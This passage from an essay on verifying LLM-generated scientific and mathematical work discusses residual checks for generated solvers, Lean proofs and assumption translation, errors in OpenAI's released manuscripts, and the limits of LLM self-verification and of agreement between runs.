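Here L(u) is the left side of the equation with the computed solution put in, f is the right side, and the bars stand for typical size over the whole region. The four residuals ranged from 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.0022. A residual of 0.0022 doesn't show that the error in the solution is about 0.2%.

One reason is that the formula has no term for the boundary. On the rod, the constant temperature of 1/16 has zero residual but is 36% too high in the middle. Another reason is that each generated solver calculates its own residual, and that calculation may contain the same mistakes as the rest of the solver.

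Even with the right equation and boundary values, the size of the error depends on how sensitive the equation is. For a rod of length 1 with correct end temperatures, the typical error is at most the typical residual divided by π² + m². When m = 4, the divisor is about 26, so a small residual guarantees a small error.

For a vibrating string, by contrast, the equation is −u″ − k²u = f, and the divisor near the lowest resonance is π² − k². If k² is 9.86, the divisor is about 0.01, so the error can be a hundred times the residual. Suppose f is 29.62 sin(2πx), for which the solution is sin(2πx). If a program returns sin(2πx) + sin(πx), the error is as large as the solution, but the relative residual is only 0.03%.

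A small error can also come with a large residual. If a program solves the rod problem without heat loss and returns sin(πx) plus a ripple of 0.001 sin(50πx), the error is 0.1% and the residual is 250%.

An engineer who doesn't know the divisor can estimate it by choosing manufactured solutions for the same equation, disturbing them in several ways, and comparing the error with the residual each time. For some problems she can calculate guaranteed limits, as Dovelos did for the electrode.

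Residuals are still good at exposing programs that fail badly. In one *AutoNumerics* example, a solver had a residual of about 32,000, and the system chose another with a residual of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the two worst errors in the study, 61% and 98%, were on problems with exact solutions, so Du and colleagues could measure them. They could not have measured such errors on the four problems they judged by residual alone, and they say the generated code is not guaranteed to converge.

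### Formal proof for questions about the world

A formal proof leaves no doubt about the steps, so it would be useful to have one for questions outside mathematics. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, propose a way to get one:

1. An LLM agent translates the question into a mathematical model and lists the assumptions it had to add.
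2. The agent derives an answer in Lean, which checks every step.
3. A scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and accepts them or sends them back.

They tried this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on four tasks, such as predicting how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Both agents reached correct answers with accepted proofs on all four. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the scientist had to read 16 to 97 of those lines.

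Medvedev and colleagues say the remaining risk lies in translating a scientific claim into Lean, because the claim has no single mathematical form. It may leave out the units, the probability distribution and the sampling method, and Lean can't supply them. Lean is also limited to deduction, and no number of measurements can prove a general theory that way. The agent therefore has to add an assumption, such as a probability model, before there is anything to prove.

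One of their tasks shows how much this can matter. Ten black balls have been taken from a box of 50, and in similar boxes 75% of the balls are black on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The task is to find the probability that the next ball is black. If somebody drew the ten at random, they are evidence that this box has more black balls than usual, and a common choice of distribution gives about 82%. If somebody looked into the box and picked out ten black ones, they are almost no evidence about the rest. The expected number of black balls is then about 37.5 at the start and 27.5 among the remaining 40, which gives 69%. Lean would accept a proof of either number from the matching assumption about how the balls were chosen.

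The trial shows that the procedure can work on small problems whose answers are fairly easy to judge, but not how often a scientist would approve a wrong assumption on a hard problem. The scientist also has to read Lean code, and one agent needed six rounds of human review for a question about fish in a lake.

Translation goes wrong even in mathematics, where the claims are already precise. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems into Lean and reviewed the results. LLMs then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The paper also reports 511 corrections of this kind in a collection of 3,604 formal statements.

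### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the problems had no answer key, since many were open problems.

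Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematical works had a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says an internal audit found the problems, while other reports credit outside experts.

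The three withdrawals out of 722 include only errors that somebody found within a day, when few people can have read much of the collection, so 0.4% is not the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

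A reader of one manuscript should therefore find out whether its main result has a Lean proof, run the checker, and compare the formal statement with the claim in the text. A Lean file is not evidence until someone has run it. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the families and recorded which had formal proofs, but did not run any of the files. If there is no formal proof, the reader should first check the manuscripts that others depend on, because one wrong sign there can invalidate several results.

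Even when a proof is correct and proves the right statement, Lean doesn't check whether the result is new. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every argument came with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Asking an LLM whether the answer is right

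The cheapest check is to ask an LLM, and GPT-4 was bad at this. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24 it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring it had to colour points so that no two connected ones matched. Blocksworld is about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised. The table gives the percentage solved:

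| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises and revises its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| A reliable program says only "right" or "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| 15 fresh attempts, a reliable program picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-criticism made the results worse on three of the four. The reliable program improved them on all four, even when GPT-4 got no feedback and just tried again, so most of the gain came from reliable checking.

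On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 7% of the wrong solutions but only 4% of the right ones. If those rates apply to its first answers, of which 16% were right, then only 11% of the answers it approved were right, so its approval was slight evidence against an answer.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models find errors that matter. LLMs found the 11 faulty statements in the *Annals* collection after people had reviewed them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an LLM-based checking system. It checked eleven OpenAI preprints and found a substantial mistake in each that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

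When an LLM finds no error in a proof, that is weak evidence that the proof is correct. In an example from the same paper, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft of another proof in twelve separate rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places. If each round had an independent 30% chance of catching it, all twelve would miss it only 1.4% of the time. More likely, the error was hard for all three models to see in the same way. These cases are OSVerify's successes, so they don't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

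False alarms happen. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results and got the reply that the result was "a serious hallucination". That verdict settles nothing, because it doesn't identify a step that somebody could examine.

As with code, an LLM's criticism is most useful when it names an error the engineer can test for. If the LLM replies that everything looks right, she can only rely on how often such replies have been right before.

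### Agreement between runs and between models

Asking an LLM the same question several times measures how consistent its answers are, but not whether they are correct. If it gives the same answer five times, it would probably give it a sixth time. But an LLM that always assumes a parabola will return the same wrong formula for the rod in every run.

Treating the runs as independent makes matching answers look far more reliable than they are. Suppose an LLM gets 75 of 100 questions right on an average run. If its errors were independent between runs, five matching answers would be right at least 99.6% of the time. But suppose it always gets 70 of the questions right, always gives the same wrong answer to 20, and varies on the other 10. Ignoring the few of those 10 on which five runs happen to match, its answers match on 90 questions and are right on 70 of them, or 78%, however many more times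 it is run.

The same is true of GPT-4 in the bottom row of the table, where taking the most common of 15 answers was hardly better than taking one.

Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. On the porous-materials questions, the best models from four providers shared four mistakes. To measure how informative agreement is, the engineer can take questions with known answers and count how often the models agree when they are right and how often they agree on a wrong answer. Those two shares are a and b in the formula above.

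Disagreement is more informative. If two runs give 0.0417 and 0.0457 for the same rod, at least one is wrong, and comparing their derivations may show where the error is.

### When checking costs as much as solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes work, but confirming that it equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) contrasts such tasks with others where checking takes almost as much work as solving. Verifying a translation more or less requires translating the text again, and verifying a number from an irregular table in a PDF requires finding the table and reading it. The essay calls it circular to have a second LLM check the first on these hard-to-check tasks, because it is unclear why anyone should trust the second one more. That objection holds unless someone has measured how often the second LLM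 accepts right and wrong answers.

The user can sometimes change the request to make checking easier. For example, if the LLM returns the two factors of a number instead of only saying "not prime", the user just has to multiply them. The refrigerant company also makes checking easier by having the LLM quote its source sentence, although the quotation won't show whether there is a better measurement elsewhere in the source.

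It may also be enough to check the part that the decision depends on. If a compound's computed lifetime is twenty years and the limit is two, the chemist only needs to rule out a tenfold error.

If neither works, the choice depends on cost. Suppose a company has an LLM translate a contract clause, and comparing the names, dates and amounts with the original takes a few minutes. A mistake would cost $2,000, and having a person translate the clause again costs $300. If the record and the quick comparison together indicate a 95% chance that the translation is right, the expected loss is $100, and the company can use it. At 77%, the expected loss is about $460, and the company should pay the translator. If it can't afford to, it can still use the LLM's version to decide whether the contract is worth pursuing, without signing anything that depends on it.
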